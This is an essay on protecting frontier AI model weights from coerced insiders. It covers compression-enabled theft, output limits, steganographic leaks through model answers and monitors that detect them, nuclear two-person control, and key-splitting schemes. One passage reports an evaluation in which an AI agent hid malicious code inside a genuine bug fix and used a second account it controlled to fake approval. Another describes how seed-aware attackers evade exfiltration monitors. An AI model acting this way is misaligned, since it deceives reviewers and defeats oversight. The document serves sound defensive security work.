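Companies routinely compress models fourfold to run them more cheaply. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how much further a thief could compress them. Unlike a company, a thief doesn't need the compressed model to run fast, and can accept a damaged file and use computing time to repair it afterwards. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of the data used to train the original. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 1.6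 percent. The paper reports this as 16-fold compression, although dividing the usual 16 bits by 1.15 gives about 14.

The evidence for larger models is thinner. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 1.52 bits and repaired with much less training, scored 48.5 percent on the same exam, where guessing scores 25. Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters. They infer this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not repair and test a model of that size. The 160-fold figure is not established enough to plan around, but a company would be mistaken to assume no compression at all.

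Brown and colleagues also estimate how much a shorter leak helps the thief. If the company has a fixed chance p of noticing the leak each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T, where T is the length of the leak in days. If p is 1 percent, a 231-day leak succeeds about 10 percent of the time. Compressing the weights so that the leak takes only 14 days raises the chance of success to about 87 percent.

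But compressing the weights requires running a program on them. In an enclave that runs only signed code, a coerced engineer would have to get that program past the reviewers or break the signature check. The limit and the signing rule therefore reinforce each other. RAND's quota scheme lacks this benefit because researchers may run any code on the server. If all 50 researchers pooled their quotas and compressed the weights 16-fold, the 40 months would shrink to two and a half.

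### Whether anyone can live with the limit

RAND advises companies to set output limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, because a thief might take only 4 bits of each weight, or only part of the model, and might know tricks that defenders don't. For SL4, it suggests capping a protected site's total output at about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year and enforcing the cap with hardware such as low-capacity cables.

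The imaginary company's limit is much looser than this. At 10 megabytes a second, about 316 terabytes could leave in a year, or 158 copies of the 2-terabyte model. A limit of 5 percent of the model's size per year would be 100 gigabytes, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second, which is roughly 3,000 times lower than the company's limit.

The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would barely affect legitimate work. Others told RAND that limits were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

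Much of this disagreement probably arises because people have different uses of a model in mind. Brown and colleagues assume a typical user generates ten pages of text a day, which is 5,000 words or roughly 30 kilobytes. If demand were spread evenly over the day, a 10-megabyte limit could serve about 29 million such users, and the 5 percent limit about 9,000. The 5 percent limit would therefore be enough for a company's own researchers but far too low for a popular product, even one that generated only text. A company could open more sites, each with its own allowance, but an attacker inside several of them could take a different part of the file from each.

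Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of the problem by designing for a company that uses its best model mainly for internal AI research. To save capacity, they suggest removing the model's long intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, and sending out summaries of results instead of raw data. They don't give a figure for the limit. They say it assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, and that a company must find other controls if this is not true.

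*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) offers a way to tighten the limit for services that answer in text. Text compresses very well, generally better than weights do, so a company could compress the answers and lower the limit. Text's advantage is smaller than it looks, because customers expect every word of an answer to arrive intact, while the thief in Brown and colleagues' experiments can tolerate a lot of damage to the weights. The paper also describes a layered arrangement in which the strongest model gives only very short answers to a weaker model's questions, and the weaker model writes the full reply to the customer. The company could then put a very tight limit on the model it most wants to protect.

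### Leaks through the model's own answers

A company that serves customers can't close the channel that carries the model's answers. An attacker who controls the server could hide data in those answers by choosing between words that fit equally well. Each answer would read normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect the hidden data.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting exfiltration by rerunning the model on the same prompts. A model picks each token partly at random, but a number called a seed fixes the random choices in advance. A trusted second machine can therefore run the same prompt with the same seed and check whether the server sent the correct tokens. Uncompromised servers occasionally fail this check because rounding differences between machines can change which token is picked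 when two are nearly tied.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that on four open models, between 0.4 and 1.75 percent of honest tokens failed to match, and 41 to 87 percent of honest responses contained at least one mismatch. An alarm that sounds at every mismatch would therefore be useless. Their monitor checks whether each mismatch falls where rounding could plausibly explain it, and adds up the evidence over many responses.

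The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each response it multiplies the score by 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, q is an upper estimate of the fraction of honest responses that contain one, and λ sets how strongly each response changes the score. With q at 0.1 and λ at 2, a suspicious response multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200, so six suspicious responses in a row at the start would trigger it. The actual monitor averages seven such scores and adjusts λ as it runs. If honest traffic keeps behaving as it did during calibration, the chance of even one false alarm stays below 1 percent, however long the monitor runs.

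When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor raised the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model, and it never did so on honest traffic. An attacker who knew the seed could hide in the near-ties and was much harder to catch. The monitor caught this attacker every time on one model at 0.026 hidden bits per token, but never within 250 responses on another model at 0.030 bits. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the 2025 scheme, with an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It missed every attack by someone without the seed and raised false alarms on all the honest traffic in the same test. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 2025 paper did not specify how to combine evidence over time.

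These results suggest that a company should keep the seed away from the people who run its servers. If a threatened engineer can't read the seed, they can only help with the kind of leak that the monitor catches within minutes on a busy service.

Even the leak that escaped is slow, needing about 500 trillion tokens to carry 2 terabytes at 0.03 bits per token. If the imaginary company's whole channel carried text, at about 4 bytes per token, sending that many tokens would take nearly seven years, or about five months if the weights were first compressed 16-fold. Both figures assume that every answer carries hidden data and that the coercer collects them all. If the coercer collected only 1 percent of the answers, even the compressed file would take about 40 years.

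Slowing the theft of weights does not protect small secrets, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also point out. A 256-bit encryption key, for example, would fit into about 8,500 tokens, the length of a long magazine article. This is a strong reason to keep keys in hardware that the server can use but cannot read.

### RAND's levels, the draft standard and current practice

RAND's three upper levels are cumulative, so a company at SL5 also has all the measures from SL3 and SL4. The table compares RAND's main technical measures with those of Thiergart and colleagues.

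| | RAND SL3 | RAND SL4 | RAND SL5 | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with the weights | Reviewed functions, quotas or a sealed room | Simple special-purpose hardware on every outside connection | Isolated network, or sealed devices that only run and fine-tune the model | Tested and signed code only, with no live sessions |
| Output limit | On flexible research access, for example 1 percent of the weights a year | On all connections, for example 5 percent a year, in hardware | 50 GB a month from the isolated network | In hardware at each enclave, with no figure yet |
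| Protection during computation | Not required | Confidential computing when available, including against physical attack | Weights inside tamper-proof devices, if the company chooses these | Decryption only in the AI chip, which controls its own memory |
| Public service | Allowed | Allowed through the special hardware | Allowed through the sealed devices | None from the secure network |

The two designs differ most on whether a company can serve the public. RAND would let a company serve customers at SL5 from sealed devices that hold the weights and can never output them, but it knew of no such device in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues give up outside connections for their secure network, which makes the design easier to build but much less attractive to a company that depends on subscription revenue. In the talk, Thiergart called it an open question whether a company could keep answering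 queries at SL5 at all.

They also differ over physical transport. RAND wants any storage device that leaves the isolated network to hold at most a hundredth of the weights, so a courier would need at least 100 devices to carry the imaginary company's model. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the output limit, and one drive could hold all the weights. A courier carrying the full weights is an obvious target for threats. The drive is useless without its key, so the courier must never have the key or be able to obtain it. Requiring physical media for large transfers also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because each enclave has to fit in a single building and the sites would have to exchange large updates by courier.

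Companies have adopted some of these measures. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls to protect its weights. The controls include rules that two people must approve access to the weights and that staff computers run only approved software, along with what the company called preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic said it expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. In an accompanying report, Anthropic wrote that its first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect".

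This is the clearest public commitment to output limits by a frontier company. However, the controls were aimed mainly at non-state attackers, and the policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders. A limit enforced outside an employee's control would still slow a coerced insider. How much it would help depends on the rate and on who can change it, and the word "preliminary" suggests that the rate was still fairly high.

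For other companies, there is little beyond informed guesses. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, and that some were well behind. Thiergart has worked with many of their security teams, which gives the estimate some credibility, but it is now a year and a half old.

### What a researcher can say aloud

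An output limit works because weights are enormous, but the ideas behind a model can be small enough to get past it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who call these ideas algorithmic insights, observe that the most valuable ones are not necessarily the hardest to steal. The attention mechanism central to modern language models, for example, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A page of notes is about 3 kilobytes, and a researcher can memorize it before leaving a sealed room.

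Such ideas are valuable. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but gets only that one model. A stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A rival state may have all three and may prefer the method to the weights, while a criminal gang has none of them and would have to find a buyer.

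People need this knowledge to do their jobs, so a company can't lock it in an enclave, but it can limit how much any one person knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues centre their scheme on this practice, called compartmentalization, and give it five levels that match those for weights. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third adds formal lists of who may know what, and the fourth separates the groups' data cryptographically, so that one group cannot read another's files. At the fifth, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive groups, and staff have restricted travel and may have to live on site.

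Dividing knowledge among researchers means that a threatened researcher can give away only one part of it, roughly as a quota limits how much of the weights can leave. It is far more intrusive than a quota, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Thiergart warned that the extreme separation usual in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strict measures were necessary against states and very expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified the expense.

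A coercer can test a file of weights more easily than a researcher's knowledge. A researcher describing a training method can leave out a crucial detail, and the coercer may not find out until an expensive training run has gone wrong. But this works only if the researcher is brave enough to lie to someone who may be holding their family hostage.

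## How two-person control works in nuclear custody

Even in a well-designed weight enclave, a few people can raise the output limit, sign code or approve a copy, and a coercer has reason to threaten each of them. Armed forces with nuclear weapons have faced a similar problem since the 1950s. They try to ensure that nobody is alone with a weapon and that nobody below the head of state can use one alone. Much of this applies to AI, except the parts that depend on a weapon being a single object.

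### Two people who both know the job

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, describes the two-person rule as the most important part of procedural security. At least two people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. Each must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised step in the task, so a guard who watches a technician without understanding the work doesn't count as the second person.

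The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires both people to be trained, assigned to the particular task and certified under a programme that screens and monitors staff for reliability. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team. An outsider who has to do a job near a weapon needs two escorts, both able to recognise a mistake. The guard at the entrance can't count as the partner of someone working inside.

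The Air Force calls an area where these rules apply a no-lone zone. It posts the signs only at the inner entrance, because signs outside would show strangers which building matters. A violation occurs when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with something, even if they touched nothing. Someone may still use the lavatory unobserved if nothing in there gives access to the weapon. Defining a violation by opportunity works well for coerced insiders because nobody has to guess what a colleague intends.

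Locks and seals restrict access after people leave. One approved way to store critical parts is in a vault with alarms that report to a staffed room elsewhere and two locks on every entrance, which no individual can open alone. During some maintenance work, the team closes a door with a numbered seal and confirms the number with someone off site, then confirms it again when breaking the seal. The team is not allowed to keep spare seals on site, so an intruder who broke one would find it hard to replace.

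Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), the two-person rule still allows one of the two officers in a launch centre to sleep on duty. Both must be awake if the container holding the codes for checking orders is unlocked, if a seal is in doubt, if the blast door is unsecured or, with a few exceptions, if anyone else is in the room.

Air Force commanders may depart from most of the rules in an emergency, but they may never use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order, even in war. AI companies also need emergency access, so that engineers can fix services that fail at night. A coercer can tell an engineer to declare an emergency to get that access. A company could follow the Air Force and allow emergency exceptions for restarting a server but never for exporting the weights.

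The U.S. Air Force studies how someone might launch a missile or release a weapon without authority. Its *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019) permanently bars anyone who gains access to these studies from serving on a two-person team that handles nuclear weapon systems, though they can still supervise such teams. They must accept the bar in writing before they get access, and may decline without penalty. AI companies also employ people to work out how an insider could steal the weights, and could easily keep them off the list of custodians. Keeping them away from the systems altogether would be harder, because the engineers who best understand the weaknesses often run those systems.

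### From the president's order to the launch

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how an American launch order passes from the president to the crews. The president contacts a command centre, probably the one in the Pentagon, and proves their identity with a code from a plastic card. The centre then broadcasts an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine, and codes that unlock the weapons. The centre could do all this within a minute.

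Each squadron of land-based Minuteman III missiles has 50 missiles and five two-officer crews. Each crew works in its own underground launch centre. When a message arrives, the crew opens a locked safe and compares the codes in the message with those on a sealed card. The missile safety rules require both officers to authenticate the order before either sends a command.

The crew then uses the unlock codes to enable the missiles, which an officer quoted in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* compares to cocking a pistol. To launch, both officers have to turn their keys in unison. At the Cold War launch centre described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both.

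All this produces only one vote, and a normal launch needs votes from two crews. The other crews can see an unauthorised command and must immediately start blocking it. The U.S. Air Force requires at least two launch centres to be able to monitor each missile and block its launch.

An officer quoted by Wiese says that one crew can't launch alone, but the safety rules imply that one crew's vote could eventually launch a missile if nobody objected. The rules set a timer of at least 30 minutes on a single vote so that other launch centres have time to notice it and stop it. Relying on a delay and a veto instead of a second approval makes sense for a force that must be able to fire after losing most of its launch centres.

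If only one centre can still monitor and block the missiles, its crew must normally erase the launch codes from its equipment and keep only the code that blocks a launch. The launch codes may be restored at high levels of alert, but only if two full crews are on duty together in that centre. An AI company could similarly suspend exports of weights whenever its second monitoring site is down.

A coercer who threatened the families of two launch officers in one centre would not control enough people to launch a weapon, because the other crews would have at least half an hour to stop them. Four coerced officers in two centres could cast two votes, but they would still need codes that normally reach them only with a presidential order. The safety rules also forbid giving any individual, courier team or installation team a combination of codes that reveals what is needed to enable or launch a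 weapon.

### A lock that the guards can't open

A permissive action link is a coded lock in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without the right code. The United States developed these locks because it had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them with allied forces. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy halted further deployments to European allies until there were plans to install the locks. In June 1962, he ordered them for all weapons assigned to NATO.

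The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memo from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner listed four possible aims, each harder to achieve than the one before:

1. stopping a lone "psychotic"
2. meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
3. preventing American or allied troops from using weapons without authority during a crisis or in combat
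4. making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a lone individual. Meeting the fourth aim would require further development, so that a weapon would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

This list doesn't mention coercion, but the problem implicitly includes it. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) includes "Rogue (or pressured) U.S. troops" among the people the lock should stop. He worked from unclassified sources and partly guessed at the design, in which the lock probably interrupts the high-voltage supply to the detonators. He advises designers of other security systems to find the one path that every use must take and block it. They should also keep the vital secret outside the lock, so that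 a thief who takes the device apart doesn't find the code.

According to Bellovin, recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong entries. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes an older type that locks until someone resets it. With a hypothetical limit of ten tries, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a 6-digit code and a 1 in 100 billion chance of guessing a 12-digit code.

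The Department of Defense describes two further protections, neither of which is on every weapon. One automatically damages critical parts if it detects tampering, and the other lets staff disable a warhead without an explosion.

These locks still work when attackers overpower the guards, as long as the guards don't have the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the combination, including the American officer guarding the weapon. Giving it to that officer would make the weapon as quick to use as before, but a coercer would again have someone on the spot to threaten. Bellovin repeats a disputed claim that the launch code for American missiles was once 00000000. If the claim is true, the lock was almost worthless against anyone who knew the code.

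The lock also gives the guards time to return. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes the lock's purpose as preventing or delaying unauthorised use, and Bellovin notes that people could bypass early versions with some difficulty. The current security standard is to deny access to the weapon and, if that fails, to do whatever is necessary to regain control immediately.

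### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never detonate otherwise. People who work on nuclear weapons call this the always/never rule. The two requirements conflict because every extra lock or approval could fail when a genuine order arrives.

Designers set numerical targets both for preventing premature detonation and for ensuring that valid orders are carried out. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a credible accident. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) explains that the US military also estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. Neither number measures the risk of coercion. Engineers can test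 a switch against fire and lightning thousands of times, but a coercer looks for weaknesses the tests missed.

The voting system is a compromise between preventing unauthorised launches and ensuring that authorised ones go ahead. Two votes out of five are enough to launch, so refusals can stop an authorised launch only if at least one officer in each of four crews refuses. Several crews can also override one that tries to block an authorised launch. The system is therefore much better at preventing a launch that nobody ordered than one that the president ordered by mistake.

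American generals initially resisted the locks. Bellovin says they resented the suggestion that officers couldn't be trusted and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. They later accepted them partly because locked weapons could safely be kept nearer the front, where Soviet troops might capture them. Engineers at an AI company may accept tighter controls if the controls similarly let them do something otherwise too risky, such as running the model in another country.

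Presidents also delegated some of their authority in advance so that forces could respond quickly. From 1956 Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States, and later allowed certain commanders to respond to major attacks if they couldn't reach the president in time. According to Knight-Boyle, standing orders from 1957 to 1968 included a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson cut back these arrangements, and the last known formal authority of this kind ended in 1992. Better communications and early warning helped make that possible. When custodians are travelling, an AI company would do better to make them easier to reach, or to wait, than to approve releases in advance or name a deputy who can act alone.

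The two-person rule does not apply to the US president, who needs nobody's approval to order a launch. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that advisers can object and officers might refuse an illegal order, but nobody has a formal veto. The usual justification is that a president warned of incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to decide before the ability to respond was at risk. Bellovin reports that the Soviet Union instead used three-party control, shared by the military, the KGB and a political officer.

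Someone who coerced a president would therefore bypass most of the system. The crews would receive a genuine message with valid codes, and authentication would confirm only that it came from the proper source. A chief executive who can overrule the custodians creates the same weakness, without a ten-minute deadline to justify it. I can't think of a commercial reason to export weights that couldn't wait for a second approval. At the imaginary company, the chief executive could be one of the five custodians, with no more power over a release than the other four.

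### Failures in practice

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a bomber, believing the warheads were dummies. The bomber stood overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require and flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day. Staff there discovered the warheads hours after it landed. The weapons had been outside proper nuclear custody for about 36 hours without anyone noticing they were missing.

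Teams handled the missiles at every stage, but several groups skipped or mishandled checks that would have revealed the warheads, apparently because they assumed that someone else had done them. A member of the flight crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the harmless ones. A second person helps only if they actually check, and a coerced insider would find it much easier to work among colleagues who sign off each other's steps out of habit.

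The cheating at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana is more worrying for two-person control. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers there had shared answers to a monthly proficiency exam, which investigators had discovered while looking into drug use. They eventually implicated about 90 officers, roughly half of the base's launch crews, including some who had known of the cheating and said nothing.

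The exam was supposed to show that each officer knew the job well enough to notice a partner's mistake. Many officers probably did, and cheated because their careers seemed to depend on perfect scores. But two-person control also requires people to report colleagues, and a large group of launch officers had chosen not to report the cheating. They did this to protect friends, and nobody had threatened them. A custodian might be just as reluctant to report a friend who was being threatened and had started behaving strangely.

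*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, 2014) draws on many such cases to warn organisations against assuming that staff follow the security rules or that insiders won't conspire. It also notes that the vault in the Northern Bank robbery would open only if two managers worked together, so the gang needed both households. Two-person control is designed to let an honest partner catch one bad actor, and it fails when someone coerces both people.

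Missile crews have some protection against this because the second vote comes from another centre and the codes come from a third location. An AI company that lets two engineers on the same team approve a copy of the weights has only the weaker protection that the bank had. The company could choose approvers from different teams and cities, which would make it harder to find and threaten both at once.

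### Comparing warheads with weights

The usefulness of nuclear practice for AI depends on how far weights resemble warheads.

| | Warhead | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | One physical object | Any number of identical files |
| Normal state | Locked and unused | Decrypted and in use all day |
| Without the code or key | Cannot be armed | Useless if encrypted, fully usable if not |
| Wrong guesses | The lock counts them | A thief can copy the file and keep guessing |
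| After theft | Guards may recapture or disable it | The company cannot recover the copy |

Model weights are most like a locked warhead when nobody is using them. Backups, retired models and the drives that couriers carry can stay encrypted while people elsewhere hold the key. A company should be able to adopt this part of nuclear practice almost unchanged.

An encrypted file needs a much longer key than a weapon does. A six-digit code is adequate on a weapon because the weapon counts wrong entries, which a file can't do. A thief who made a thousand guesses a second would try every six-digit code in about 17 minutes, and real computers are far faster. Good encryption uses a 256-bit key, which is impossible to guess but too long for almost anyone to remember. If a hardware security module stores the key, staff can unlock the module with a shorter code, and it can count wrong attempts as the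 weapon does.

A nuclear weapon can stay locked for decades without ever being used, but a company earns money from its model weights only by decrypting them and computing with them. Decrypting the weights inside the chip, as described earlier, would keep usable copies away from staff, but current hardware does this only partly. Until the hardware improves, two-person access and output limits have to protect the running copies.

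Two-person access works well for rare operations, such as copying weights to a new site or raising an output limit. A company can write a fixed procedure for each, as the Air Force does when it requires crews to perform critical steps exactly as written. The second person can then compare the file, the destination and the command with an approved list. Research code is much harder to check because the second person has to understand something new each time. If researchers at the imaginary company submit 200 programs a day to run in the enclave, and a careful review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 50 hours a day, enough to occupy six full-time reviewers. Tired reviewers would probably start approving programs without reading them properly, much as the crews at Minot skipped their checks.

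Officers in a launch centre can also see whether a partner is frightened or has an unexpected visitor, which engineers approving a request from home cannot do. If there are only a few exports a year, bringing the approvers into a guarded room seems well worth the travel and delay.

Recapture is the part of nuclear custody that transfers least to model weights. Fences, locks and guards slow an attacker until more guards arrive, and those guards can still try to retake the weapon. A company has no comparable way to recover stolen weights, and disabling its own copies would hurt only the company.

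Theft of model weights is also harder to notice. The staff at Barksdale could see six warheads that weren't supposed to be there, and an inventory at Minot would have shown six missing. When someone copies a file of weights, the original stays in place and still passes every integrity check. The company can count the copies it has made, but the only signs of an unauthorized copy may be in the records of who read the file and what left the enclave.

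## Splitting keys and approvals among several people

One officer can't launch a missile alone, partly because the two launch switches are too far apart for one person to turn at once. An encryption key has no such physical barrier, since it is only a number and anyone who knows it can use it alone. But cryptographers can divide a key among n custodians so that any k of them can use it and fewer than k learn nothing about it. An AI company could require such a quorum to decrypt backups of its weights, sign code for the enclave, or raise the output limit. A quorum helps much less if the coercer can threaten several custodians at once, or one administrator who can bypass them all.

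### Hiding a number on a curve

Cutting a key into pieces makes it easier for each holder to guess the whole. If two custodians each hold half of an eight-digit code, either of them has to try at most 10,000 combinations to find the missing half, instead of 100 million for the whole code. The payment card industry's security rules, which myctrl.tools reproduces, do not accept a key divided this way and instead require split knowledge. Securitm's *Requirement 3.7.6* defines split knowledge as an arrangement where each person's component reveals nothing about the other components or the original key.

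Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard way to do this in 1979. It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. To share a secret among five custodians so that any three can recover it, a computer draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, then gives each custodian one point on the curve. Suppose the secret is 42 and the computer picks 10 and 3 at random for the other two coefficients:

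f(x) = 42 + 10x + 3x²

All the arithmetic wraps around at 101, a prime number, as hours do at 12, so 130 becomes 29. Custodians 1 to 5 receive f(1) to f(5), which are 55, 74, 99, 29 and 66.

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by computing 3 × 55 − 3 × 74 + 99 = 42. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which custodians take part. Custodians 2, 3 and 4 would use the multipliers 6, −8 and 3, which give −261. Adding 101 three times gives 42 again.

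Custodians 1 and 2 can work out that the secret equals custodian 3's share minus 57. But that share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so the secret is too. A faster computer doesn't help them, because their two shares don't rule out any possible secret. Real systems work the same way with numbers of about 256 bits.

The card industry's rules for PINs, in Securitm's *PIN Security Requirements*, let one custodian in a 3-of-5 scheme hold two of the shares, so two people can rebuild the key. That still meets the rules' aim of dual control, but it leaves a coercer with one fewer person to threaten. The rules also bar a custodian who used to hold one share from later receiving another if the two together would reveal the key, since the custodian may remember the first.

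Shamir's basic method doesn't check whether a share is genuine. A threatened custodian could therefore write down a wrong number, and a coercer with exactly three shares would learn only that the key didn't work, not whose share was false. Later schemes add check values that let honest custodians spot a bad share. A coercer who obtained the check values could also use them to test the victim's share, so the company should keep them inside the custodians' devices.

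### Signing without assembling the key

Using a key divided by Shamir's method requires combining three shares on one machine, which then holds the full key. A coerced engineer who runs that machine can copy the key, and the coercer can then use it repeatedly without the custodians. The computer that first divided the key is just as sensitive.

Threshold signatures avoid both problems. Each custodian's device uses its share to compute part of a digital signature, and the parts add up to one ordinary signature. In a Schnorr signature, which is a common type, the signer computes

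z = r + c × s

where s is the private key, r is a fresh random number and c is a number that depends on the message. In the example above, s is 3 times the first share, minus 3 times the second, plus the third. Each device can therefore multiply its own share by its own multiplier and by c, add a random number of its own, and send out only the result. The three results add up to z, although no device has ever held s. The devices can also create their shares jointly at the start, each contributing some randomness, so that the full key never exists anywhere. Practical designs, such as the FROST scheme that Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, add steps to stop a dishonest participant from exploiting the random numbers.

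When custodians are under threat, it matters a great deal whether they rebuild a key or produce a threshold signature. Someone who has rebuilt a key can use it for anything, whereas a threshold signature covers only one message, such as an instruction to send a particular file to a particular data centre before Friday. Hardware at the edge of the enclave can store the public key and block any transfer that lacks a valid signature. A coercer who has forced three custodians to approve one release would have to force three more approvals for the next.

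Companies that hold cryptocurrency already use this technology. *Enhanced Controls*, a guide to protecting such holdings, suggests considering it once a single account contains more than $10 million or a tenth of the organisation's assets, and gives 3-of-5 and 5-of-9 as example thresholds.

### Changing the shares

A patient coercer might get one share this year, another next year and a third the year after. In 1995 Amir Herzberg and colleagues published a way to make old shares useless without changing the key. The custodians' devices choose a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at zero and add its values to their shares.

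Suppose the curve is 20x + 9x². It adds 29, 76, 40, 22 and 22 to the five shares, which become 84, 49, 38, 51 and 88. The first three custodians now compute 3 × 84 − 3 × 49 + 38 = 143, which wraps around to 42 as before. A coercer who combined the old shares of custodians 1 and 2 with the new share of custodian 3 would get 82, which is useless.

Each device contributes part of the random curve, so nobody knows all of it. If the devices refresh their shares every week, the coercer must get three shares from the same week. The devices must also erase their old shares, and a forgotten backup of each device would undo the benefit. The company can use a similar procedure to remove a custodian who resigns. Refreshing doesn't help if the coercer already has three shares from one week or a copy of the weights.

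### Approvals that an administrator can override

Most approval rules in ordinary companies don't use this mathematics. A program checks that two accounts have approved a request and then grants access. An administrator who can edit the program, appoint an approver or reset a colleague's login can complete the approval alone, and a well-informed coercer would threaten that administrator. A coercer needs only as many people as the smallest group that can complete the operation by any route, whatever k the company's policy sets.

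These programs also count accounts rather than people, and a second account is easier to obtain than a second person's approval. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account it controlled to make the change appear approved. A coerced employee with permission to create accounts could do the same by creating one for a fictitious colleague.

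An administrator can't supply a missing share by changing a setting, so a cryptographic quorum is much harder to override. But it protects only operations that need the key. While a model is running, its decrypted weights are already in the chips' memory, and someone who can read that memory doesn't need the custodians. A coercer might also find an engineer who can reprogram the hardware at the enclave's edge to accept a different public key. The company would need to require the same quorum to change that hardware, appoint custodians or lower the number of shares required.

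### The odds when threats are random

Suppose each custodian has a 5 percent chance of giving in to a coercer during some period, independently of the others. One custodian with sole control fails 5 percent of the time. If two custodians must both approve, the chance that both give in is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. For any k of n custodians, the chance is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

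where p is the chance that one custodian gives in and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. There are ten ways for exactly three of five custodians to give in, five ways for exactly four and one way for all five. Together these have a probability of about 0.12 percent.

However, threats to custodians are often related. A government might detain all the custodians at a company retreat, or a gang might get a list of their home addresses. If there is a further chance q that the coercer controls all the custodians at once, the total becomes q + (1 − q) × P. The table uses a q of 1 percent.

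| Custodians needed | Independent threats only | With a 1% chance of a joint threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% |
| 3 of 10 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Once the calculation includes a joint threat, it hardly matters whether the company requires two custodians or five. Raising the quorum from three of five to four of five reduces the risk from 1.1 percent to 1.0 percent, while keeping it at three and halving the chance of a joint threat would reduce the risk to about 0.6 percent. The 5 percent and 1 percent are invented because nobody knows the real figures, but the result is similar whenever a joint threat is much more likely than three separate ones. A company in that position should spend money on keeping custodians independent of one another before requiring more signatures.

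### A coercer who chooses the easiest three

Coercers look for the people who are easiest to threaten. Suppose three of five custodians must approve, and coercing each of the five would take 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 weeks of preparation. The coercer picks the first three and needs 10 weeks. If the company adds a sixth custodian who would take 12 weeks, the coercer still needs 10. If the sixth would take only 1 week, the coercer needs 6. As long as the number of required approvals stays the same, adding a custodian can never make the coercer's task harder, and may make it easier.

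If threats are random, requiring any three of ten people instead of any three of five increases the risk that three will independently give in about tenfold, because there are many more possible groups of three.

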